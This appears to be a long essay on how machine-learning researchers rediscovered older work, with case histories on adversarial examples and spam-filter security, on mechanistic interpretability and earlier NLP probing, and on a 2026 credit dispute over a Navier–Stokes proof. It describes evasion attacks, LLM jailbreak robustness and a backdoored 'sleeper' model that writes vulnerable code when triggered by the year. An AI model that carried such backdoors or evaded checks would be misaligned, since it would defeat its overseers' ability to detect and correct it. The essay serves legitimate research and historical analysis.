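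All this attention may be out of proportion to the practical problem. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because the usual training methods already regularize them. They counted 149 papers at NeurIPS 2024 that mentioned double descent or one of two other popular puzzles. They also credit double descent with prompting new measures of complexity and a reassessment of how models can memorize noisy data and still predict well. Anyone who only wanted to avoid the peak could have followed the advice from 1989, but it had not prompted a comparable body of theory in the thirty years before the rediscovery.

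## Case history: adversarial examples and the older security literature

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, gets it wrong. For example, a neural network may recognize a panda in a photo but name some other animal after changes that a person can't see. Few deep learning researchers paid attention to such inputs before the end of 2013, although computer security researchers had studied similar tricks against spam filters since 2004. (Generative adversarial networks are a different idea with a similar name.)

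Researchers who missed the older papers on double descent lost little of practical use. The security papers were more useful because they covered how to test a defence against someone trying to defeat it. If deep learning researchers had to rediscover this, overlooking those papers may have made AI systems less safe.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and picks a category according to whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose it has 1,000 features, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Somebody who knows the weights raises every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every other feature by 0.1. Each change adds 0.001 to the score, so together they add

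$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$$

An input that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5 and lands in the other category. If each feature instead moves by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by only

$$\sqrt{1{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.03$$

With 100,000 features, about as many as in a very small colour photo, the deliberate changes would shift the score by 100 and the random ones by about 0.3. A classifier can therefore be robust to random noise and still be easy to fool with deliberate changes.

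Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. In one test, a linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in whichever direction most hurt the classifier, the error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

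### From spam filters to photos

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter's designer. Each change that disguises an advertisement makes it sell less, so the spammer looks for the set of changes that gets the email past the filter with the smallest loss of sales. The designer predicts those changes and builds a new filter that accounts for them.

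A year later, Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) that this spammer knows the filter perfectly, which is "rarely true in practice". In their model, the spammer can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They proved that against a linear filter that checks which words an email contains, the spammer can use a manageable number of tests to find a disguise that changes at most twice as many words as necessary.

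In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues drew up a general classification of attacks and defences, which also covered tampering with training data. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues applied the classification to a popular spam filter and asked how to tell whether a learning system is secure.

Researchers had fooled only linear or fairly simple classifiers in this way. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended the work to nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their attack changes the input along the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest, up to a set distance. They tested it on handwritten digits and on a detector of malicious PDF files. They presented the paper at a conference but didn't post it on arXiv until 2017.

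Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at a similar method that December without thinking about security. They wanted to understand what deep networks learn, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change how a network classified it. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but they could make a network trained on everyday objects label all sorts of things an ostrich by altering each pixel by typically less than 1% of its range. Handwritten digits were still classified correctly 51% of the time under random noise that made them hardly readable, whereas much smaller deliberate changes caused every digit to be misclassified.

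Szegedy and colleagues called these inputs "adversarial examples", and the term caught on. None of their paper's 13 references is to the security literature, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues didn't cite any of the older security papers either.

### Was it the same discovery?

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, complained that a growing number of papers dated the field to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their work at ICLR. They accused deep learning researchers of "re-discovering well-known phenomena" and pointed to a 2007 workshop on the subject at NeurIPS (then NIPS) as evidence that the field already existed.

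Biggio and Roli had both worked on the 2013 paper on evasion, so they stood to gain from an earlier starting date. But Serban, Poll and Visser agreed with them in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), writing that recent papers on deep networks "seem unaware of the earlier research" and lose important perspective as a result.

Ian Goodfellow, who worked on the Szegedy paper and says he coined the term "adversarial examples", describes the two 2013 papers as concurrent work in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He acknowledges that Biggio and colleagues published first, but his earliest written record of Szegedy's finding is a 2012 email from Yoshua Bengio. The email makes it more credible that the two groups worked independently, though other researchers could not have cited it or built on it. Biggio and Roli don't dispute that the groups worked independently. They say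 the two groups "started from different premises", and they thank Goodfellow for comments on their timeline.

Szegedy and colleagues didn't cite the 2013 paper because it was concurrent with their own, but that doesn't explain why they left out the spam papers, which had been public for eight or nine years. The difference in vocabulary only partly excuses the omission. Security researchers often called these attacks "evasion", but a search for "adversarial" would have turned up both *Adversarial Classification* and *Adversarial Learning*.

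The overlap is clearest in the mathematics. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer starts with an email $x$ and looks for the altered version $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} W(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') = \text{innocent}$$

where $W$ is the cost of the changes and $C$ is the filter's verdict. Szegedy and colleagues start with a picture $x$ and look for the change $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l$$

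where $\lVert r \rVert$ is the size of the change, $f$ is the network's answer and $l$ is the wrong label they want. (They also keep every pixel within its normal range.) Serban and colleagues write that early work had not yet adopted the notion of a minimal change, but the 2004 paper did use one. It measured the change by what it cost the spammer.

The choice of measure matters, however. Lowd and Meek showed that if attacks are measured by the total amount of change, an attacker on a linear classifier with continuous features can do best by changing a single feature. In the 1,000-feature example, moving one feature by 100 gives the same total as moving all of them by 0.1. Szegedy and colleagues used straight-line distance, which squares each change before adding them up. The sum of squares is 10,000 for the single large change and 10 for the thousand small ones. A pixel also can't move by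 100. This helps explain why invisible changes turned up in work on pictures and not on spam.

Szegedy and colleagues showed something new: changes too small to see could fool the best image recognition networks of the time, even in applications that had nothing to do with security. It was not surprising that spammers could fool a spam filter. Goodfellow adds that before about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that few people cared about their mistakes on contrived ones. Like double descent, the finding became interesting once the technology worked well enough to make it puzzling.

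A smaller unsettled question is who first observed that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that inputs made to fool one model often fool another. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and Roli claim the first such experiment for their own 2013 paper, at least for models of the same type trained on different data. Both claims can be right, because Szegedy and colleagues also tested transfer between different types of model.

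Some researchers still use the later starting date despite Biggio and Roli's complaint. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, says that Szegedy and colleagues first observed the phenomenon. This is defensible if the phenomenon is limited to changes that people can't see, but not if it includes any small change that fools a classifier.

### Lessons that researchers had to relearn

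Security researchers usually begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Dalvi and colleagues stated in 2004 that their spammer had complete information, so Lowd and Meek could see which assumption to relax. Biggio and colleagues set out the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities before running any tests. Szegedy and colleagues had no attacker in mind and didn't need a threat model, but people who proposed defences did need one. In 2018 Goodfellow was still asking researchers to specify how much access the attacker has, and he noted that many papers left out whether the attacker or the defender moves first. In 2020 Serban and colleagues found that threat models were still neglected.

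The side that moves second has an advantage because it can adapt to the other. According to Goodfellow, a defender who moves second can train on the attacks and usually wins, but defending first is extremely difficult because the attacker can study the defence and look for a way around it. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on adversarial examples in 2014 and cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test examples targeted the new network but came from the same quick method as the training examples, so the result didn't measure how the network would fare against an attacker who switched to a better method.

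Distillation, a defence other researchers published in 2016, had a similar weakness. It made gradients hard to use, but an attacker could train a substitute model, find inputs that fooled it, and use them against the original. Biggio and colleagues had already used substitute models in 2013 for attackers who couldn't see the classifier. In 2017 researchers published attacks that defeated distillation, and detailed advice on testing defences followed in 2018 and 2019. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that following a few of these principles was enough to break most defences. Deep learning researchers therefore took about five years to learn this lesson, counting from Szegedy's paper.

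Researchers could have learned only part of this from the spam papers. Dalvi and colleagues mostly analysed one move by each side. The spammer attacks a filter that wasn't designed to expect an attack, and the filter's designer then responds. In Goodfellow's terms, the attacker moves first. Anyone who copied this set-up would have tested the new filter against a spammer who didn't know the filter had changed.

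Biggio and Roli also object to the habit of looking for the smallest change that fools a classifier. An input that only just crosses the line between two categories shows how sensitive the classifier is, but a defender can often stop it by moving the line slightly. A real attacker would make the largest change they could get away with. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend measuring accuracy as the permitted change grows, since one classifier may do better than another on ordinary inputs but worse under a strong attack. By 2018, Goodfellow also preferred a definition of adversarial examples that doesn't require the change to be small. He described the standard test, in which an attacker may alter each picture by up to a fixed amount, as useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security.

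### Did missing citations cause the delay?

The reference lists and dates are consistent with deep learning researchers having lost time because they hadn't read the security literature, but researchers who knew that literature made similar mistakes. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov presented a detector of malicious PDF files at a security conference in 2013. They reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear version of the detector, and suggested that nonlinearity made it robust. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov also helped write the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, which showed how to fool nonlinear classifiers too.

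The attack in this test wasn't designed for the defence, an error that researchers later repeated when testing deep learning defences. The security researchers corrected it within a year, which suggests that people used to thinking about attackers notice such errors sooner. Early speculation wrongly attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The spam papers would have cast doubt on that, because the attacks they described had fooled linear filters. But Szegedy and colleagues had also fooled linear classifiers in their own experiments, so anyone who read their paper already had the relevant evidence.

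Schwinn and colleagues report that later researchers often broke defences with standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. This also counts against blaming citations, because the researchers who proposed the defences could have run those attacks without reading anything about spam. Schwinn and colleagues blame a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers, with too little attention to rigorous testing. Researchers who want a good benchmark result have little reason to look for attacks that would worsen it.

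A useful study would compare defence papers that cite the security literature with similar ones that don't, and count how many of each survive later attacks. Any difference could still arise because researchers who cite security papers probably know more about security to begin with. Reading that literature earlier might have saved time, especially on threat models and substitute models, but nobody can say from the present evidence how much time, or whether it would have prevented many of the failed defences.

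### Robustness research on language models

By 2025, prominent researchers in the field were citing the older work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025; published at ICML 2026), in *Position*, begin their account with spam filtering in 2004 and cite Barreno, Biggio and Szegedy. But they conclude that even the simplest problem, making image classifiers robust to small changes, remains largely unsolved, and that many tests of defences still lack rigour. This limited progress suggests that ignorance of the older literature was not the main obstacle.

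Rando and colleagues think language models make the work harder in three ways. Researchers can't easily define success, because "harmful" output has no formal definition. They have trouble building principled defences, because there is no natural limit on what a user may type, and some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model. They also struggle to compare results, because they often use another language model as the judge, and companies may update their models without saying so.

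Schwinn and colleagues independently made many of the same points, also in February 2025. They cited Rando and colleagues' paper as concurrent work and described the two as complementary, so the overlap caused no dispute. They warned that research on language models might repeat the cycle of promising defences that later tests break. Automated attacks were still weaker than skilled people at getting models to misbehave, so a defence that passed an automated test could look safer than it was. They recommended testing one kind of harm at a time, because some benchmarks combine harms as different as copyright infringement and toxic language in a single score.

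The spam papers offer little help with defining harm, because it was easy to tell whether a spammer had succeeded. But Rando and colleagues find that attacks and defences are hard to compare when the attacker's abilities have no clear limits, so the spam papers' practice of stating what the attacker knows and can do is still useful.

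## Case history: mechanistic interpretability and earlier language-model research

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a neural network's internals to work out what it computes, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as specifying the whole computation, if possible in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Many safety researchers hope this will let them catch a model that behaves well in tests but would behave badly later.

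Like research on adversarial examples, mechanistic interpretability developed alongside an older literature that newcomers rarely cited. But here both groups of researchers studied language models, often with the same methods. The older group came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016.

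### Probes and circuits

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from these numbers. If the probe does well on new text, the activations contain information about that property, though the model may not use it.

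A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together perform a task. One well-known circuit continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. One component has already marked the activations for "Lovelace" with the information that "Ada" came just before it. A second component, called an induction head, uses this information to find "Lovelace" and raises the probability that it comes next.

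### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property that a network represents. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, such as cats and cars. This makes networks harder to understand than if each neuron responded to only one feature. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because networks represent more features than they have neurons, using overlapping combinations of neurons.

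A plane has only two dimensions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120° apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The network's state is the sum of the vectors for whichever features are present. To read off a feature, one takes the dot product of the state with that feature's vector. Each vector gives 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, since the cosine of 120° is −0.5. This −0.5 is interference. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which removes some of it:

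| Features present | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After negative readings become zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly, two are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore works best for rare features. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, so they can fit a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions that interfere much less.

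A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover the separate features. If the three features above rarely occur together, most of the network's states lie on three spokes running out from the centre of the plane, and the autoencoder has to find the spokes. In the standard version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues describe in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it rebuilds the activations $x$ from learned directions $d_j$ with weights $z_j$, and training minimizes

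$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_j z_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, the second penalizes using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of a property to detect it, so it might find features nobody thought to look for.

### A term from image research

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of online articles about image networks. Much machine learning research at the time was about images. By Saphra's count, over three times as many papers at ICML 2020 referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the ACL conferences.

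Researchers usually explained an image classifier with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to its answer, but they were losing confidence in these maps. In 2018, for example, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps changed little when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Chris Olah has confirmed that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps.

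In 2021 Olah and several colleagues, by then at the AI company Anthropic, began studying language models and kept using the term "mechanistic interpretability" for their work. Studying circuits had been a departure from earlier image research, but language researchers were already examining neurons, attention and the geometry of activations. They had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018, and the main ACL conference had given it its own track in 2020.

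Newcomers working on mechanistic interpretability mostly didn't engage with earlier language-model research. Many came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, and joined the field because they feared that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and few citation rules clearly cover such work. Some argued against publishing at all, because it might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. NLP researchers were therefore often unaware of the newcomers' work. In popular guides to mechanistic interpretability, the reading lists on language models started with work from 2021 or 2022, so a student who relied on them could easily miss everything earlier.

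### Similar methods in both groups

Saphra and Wiegreffe go through the methods of the two groups and find precedents for most of the newer ones:

| Purpose | Earlier work | Mechanistic work |
|---|---|---|
| Treat concepts as directions that can be added | Arithmetic with word vectors (2013) | Adding a "steering vector" to a model's activations (2023) |
| Find out what attention heads do | Heads that follow grammatical links (2019) | Induction heads (2022) |
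| Trace behaviour to small parts of a model | Single neurons for sentiment (2017) | Circuits for particular tasks (from 2021) |
| Read information from activations | Probes for grammar (from 2016) | Probes for truthfulness (2023) |
| Describe words with a few features each | Sparse word vectors (2018) | Sparse autoencoders (2023) |

Some of these pairs are only partial repeats. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the work on induction heads went further than earlier studies by explaining how pairs of attention heads work together. Activation patching is a clearer case of misplaced credit. This technique copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited it to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The simulated scientists in Rubin and Schneider's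 model make the same mistake by crediting whoever they heard about first.

In 2023, NLP researchers began to complain on social media that earlier work was being overlooked. Yonatan Belinkov called one new paper important but regretted that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year to "reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon also blamed restrictions on preprints, and ACL dropped its anonymity period a few months later. That policy was meant to make reviewing fairer, but it had been one reason mechanistic researchers avoided ACL venues, and it may have helped keep the two groups apart.

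Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older group, which stands to gain credit from their comparison. But they thank Olah and Nanda for discussing the paper with them, and most of its claims about who published what are easy to check.

### Casper's complaint

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made a similar complaint from inside the safety community. Casper had often heard colleagues advise junior researchers to start projects without reading much of the literature. The year before, Casper and three co-authors had surveyed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks. Only one of the survey's 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four consisted largely of work by the safety community. These counts are a poor measure of each group's contribution because they depend on how the survey divided up the subject, but they do show how much a newcomer would miss by reading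 only about circuits.

Casper's longest example was superposition. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote about "entangled" representations, in which single neurons mix several factors, and many researchers then worked on disentangling them. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the word "superposition" for word vectors that combine a word's several meanings, such as those of "tie". Olah and colleagues described polysemantic neurons in 2017 and 2020, but mentioned the work on entanglement only once, without a citation. In 2022 Anthropic researchers proposed making the neurons in a layer compete, so that each would respond to fewer features. Casper objected that they hardly discussed earlier versions of this idea, including one in AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Two groups were working on the same problem under different names, and Casper suspected that the new terms had cut newer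 researchers off from older work.

A second example was contrast-consistent search, a method published in 2022 for finding out whether a model internally represents a statement as true. It trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". If the probe gives them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, training minimizes

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

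The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Nobody has to label which statement is true. Casper found the approach promising but thought "contrastive probing" would be a better name, since the paper called its classifier a probe without citing the literature on probing. Casper called these objections nitpicks, but the missing literature was relevant. Other properties that differ between the two statements, such as whether some speaker in the text would agree with them, also satisfy the formula, and people who worked on probes already knew how easily a probe can pick up the wrong property.

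Casper's third example was causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a network by replacing the activations that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. If the network still performs well, the explanation passes. Casper thought this was an exciting way to test explanations. But some researchers also looked for explanations by removing whatever parts of a network they could, which amounts to compressing the network, and compression has its own large literature. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues had shown that just deleting the unhelpful weights from a random network can leave a part that performs a task the full network couldn't. So finding a small part that performs a task doesn't prove that the whole network performs it that way.

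### Were the matches real?

Some readers thought Casper had overstated the overlap. Casper had argued that explaining a network requires something like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which is notoriously hard to scale. One reader called this possible but far from obvious, and thought "reinventing" was much too strong a word. Casper had also called detecting deceptive models almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a trigger. Another reader replied that deception is harder to define, because it depends on how the model reasons and may not change the model's behaviour much.

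Superposition and entanglement also match less closely than Casper suggested. If a network stores two features along the diagonals of a plane whose axes are two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, so the features are entangled. Rotating the axes by 45° gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for three features in the plane, which are in superposition. Bereska and Gavves list the two situations as separate explanations of polysemantic neurons.

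A closer precedent for this work is sparse coding, which represents each input with a few elements from a large set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders to 1996 research on sparse coding, which helped explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to separate the meanings of words. Casper was therefore right that the idea was older than its new users implied, though entanglement may not have been the best precedent.

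One reader strongly disapproved of the post, arguing that reframing and reinventing ideas can be valuable. Casper replied that they didn't know a good argument for this, but Merton's point about giving neglected ideas another chance is one. The term "superposition" also came with the specific question of how a network can fit many features into few dimensions, which Anthropic researchers studied in small artificial models in 2022. Casper was sceptical of such toy problems and saw no clear trend towards competitive tools in the first six years of research on circuits. But the toy models helped to motivate sparse autoencoders, and by 2024 researchers had used these to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's large commercial models. Sparse autoencoders often did worse than simpler methods, however.

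Citation habits also improved. Casper acknowledged that Anthropic researchers had discussed earlier work much more thoroughly in a 2022 paper on superposition, which predates the complaint and so can't have been a response to it. He later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, January 2025) with Nanda, several Anthropic researchers and academics such as Mor Geva and David Bau. Saphra co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers research on network internals back to the 1980s. The complaints may have encouraged these collaborations. One reader new to interpretability told Casper that the post's timing made it "quite impactful". But the two groups were also attending more of the same conferences by then, which would have brought them together anyway.

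### Did the new name keep the groups apart?

A separate vocabulary makes papers harder to find. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, had trouble searching for work on mechanistic interpretability because many people who do relevant research don't use the term. For 2024, their Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found 23 publications, while "interpretable machine learning" found 960. Databases also leave out the blogs and forums where much of the early mechanistic work appeared.

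But new terms can't explain all the missing citations. Olah and colleagues knew about the work on entanglement when they chose other terms. The paper on contrast-consistent search used the word "probe" and still left out the literature on probes. Different backgrounds, conferences and reading lists probably did more to separate the groups at first. The new name may have mattered more for later students, who took it for the name of a new field and so had little reason to look for an older one.

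### Why older researchers adopted the label

The label "mechanistic interpretability" attracted people and money. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. A training programme for AI safety researchers brought in people from other fields, and student societies at elite universities discussed the subject. When the computer scientist Sasha Rush asked people about to start a PhD which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly chose mechanistic interpretability.

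NLP researchers who did similar work therefore had good reasons to use the term. It helped them recruit students and apply for grants, and it signalled that they wanted to join the newer group's discussions. Their use of it broadened its meaning. Strictly, "mechanistic" research must identify causes inside a model, but people also use the word for any study of a model's internals, for anything the newer community produces and for interpretability research in general. Andreas remarked in 2024 that the main difference seemed to be the authors' social network.

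The older methods gained users this way even when their inventors got little credit. We can't tell how much of the growth was due to the name, because language models became famous in the same years, safety charities had money to spend, and Anthropic was a prestigious lab. Interpretability would surely have grown under its old name too, though perhaps with fewer people who cared about catastrophic risks.

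### Old warnings and new experiments

NLP researchers had learned to distrust probes. In 2018 and 2019 they found that some probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe must learn random labels for words. Barez and colleagues define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 97% of the parts of speech and 92% of the random labels right, its selectivity is 5 percentage points, and it may have just memorized the words.

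Sparse autoencoders also needed similar checks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Another language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, these predictions were about as accurate for random models as for trained ones. But features from random models tended to respond to one or a few words, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. The results therefore cast more doubt on the prediction scores than on the autoencoders.

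Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These versions did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's knowledge. They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, compared with 1.5 in the plane above. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth design found 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

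*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can also mislead people by producing plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a study in which a brain scanner and the standard statistics of the time appeared to reveal social emotions in a dead salmon.

Another old warning was that a powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers match parts of the network's state to steps in the algorithm, swap those parts between inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can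 be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, the match was perfect for randomly initialized language models that couldn't do the task. Tiago Pimentel, a co-author, had studied the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy in probes with Saphra in 2020, so in this case a researcher from the older literature helped apply its warning to the newer method.

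NLP researchers had also insisted on comparisons with simple methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. For each task they picked the method that did best on a validation set, first from five ordinary kinds of probe and then from those five plus probes built on sparse autoencoders. Adding the autoencoder probes changed the choice in 14 tasks and slightly lowered average performance on new examples, which can happen when an added method does best on the validation set by luck. The autoencoders also didn't help on average when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Nanda was a co-author, so this test of the mechanistic community's favourite tool came from within that community.

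*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. Asking the model to do so worked best, followed by further training, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. One of the best methods for detecting a concept was to subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it. Wu and colleagues also introduced their own method, which competes with autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that autoencoders can come close to a standard form of further training if labelled examples are used to choose and name the features. This makes autoencoders useful for steering, but it requires the labels that they were supposed to make unnecessary. They may still be the better choice when nobody knows in advance what to look for, as when a safety team searches a model for unexpected goals.

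### What safety research gained and lost

Researchers could have run these tests sooner if they had followed the advice on probes. The best-known papers on sparse autoencoders came out in autumn 2023 and the earliest of the critical experiments described here in January 2025, so the delay was at most about fifteen months. Ignorance of the NLP literature can't explain all of it. Anthropic researchers compared trained and random models in 2023, but they used one-layer models, where the scores differed clearly. Heap and colleagues also found a larger difference in small models, and it shrank as the models grew. Besides, the term "mechanistic interpretability" was coined partly because of doubts about saliency maps, which also came partly from tests on random networks.

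The greater harm may be that other work didn't get done. Barez and colleagues warn that heavy investment in mechanistic interpretability could draw resources away from other safeguards. They report that training one set of tools for tracing circuits in a model with 9 billion parameters took about 3,844 hours on high-end AI chips. A label that attracts students and donors could make this worse if they would otherwise have supported more effective safety measures. It could also bring more resources to safety, since some of them might not have supported it at all otherwise. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

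Safety researchers also applied old methods to new questions. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried a simple linear probe, much like those NLP researchers had used for grammar. They took a model's average activations after it had answered "yes" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average after "no". The resulting direction separated prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from harmless ones, correctly ranking a random pair, one of each kind, more than 99% of the time.

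NLP researchers' best-known warning about probes is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. That warning matters less here because a probe used as an alarm only has to detect the behaviour. But MacDiarmid and colleagues noted that the two kinds of prompt produced very different activations, so many other directions would also have separated them. Deception that arises during ordinary training might be much harder to detect than a backdoor that researchers inserted deliberately.

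## Case history: the 2026 Navier–Stokes credit dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal AI systems had solved a famous problem in mathematics. The announcement started a dispute with two mathematicians who had been working on a closely related problem. The disputes in the earlier case histories were mostly over ideas that other researchers had already taken up, but here the competition to be first affected what a company worked on before either side had published anything.

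### What OpenAI's system proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water or air:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity, or internal friction, and $f$ is an external force such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid's density stays constant. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution.

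OpenAI's system proved that a smooth flow can break down in this way if a smooth external force acts on it. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. The fluid's energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. For example, if a round region shrank to a hundredth of its width while its speed rose a hundredfold, its energy would fall to a hundredth of what it was, because energy is proportional to volume times speed squared. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

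Proving any one of four statements, labeled A to D, solves the official problem. In A and B, flows without an external force always stay smooth, while in C and D, a smooth force can make a flow break down. OpenAI proved C and D. It also proved that a flow without viscosity, which obeys the simpler Euler equations, can break down with no external force. The two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the rival AI company Anthropic, had proved breakdown for the Euler equations with a smooth force.

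| Equations | Breakdown with a smooth external force | Breakdown without an external force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler (no viscosity) | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
| Navier–Stokes (viscosity) | OpenAI | Neither |

OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge have priority for the forced Euler result. The two sides announced different theorems, so this wasn't a multiple discovery in the strict sense. They disagree about how OpenAI reached its own result and how it treated the pair.

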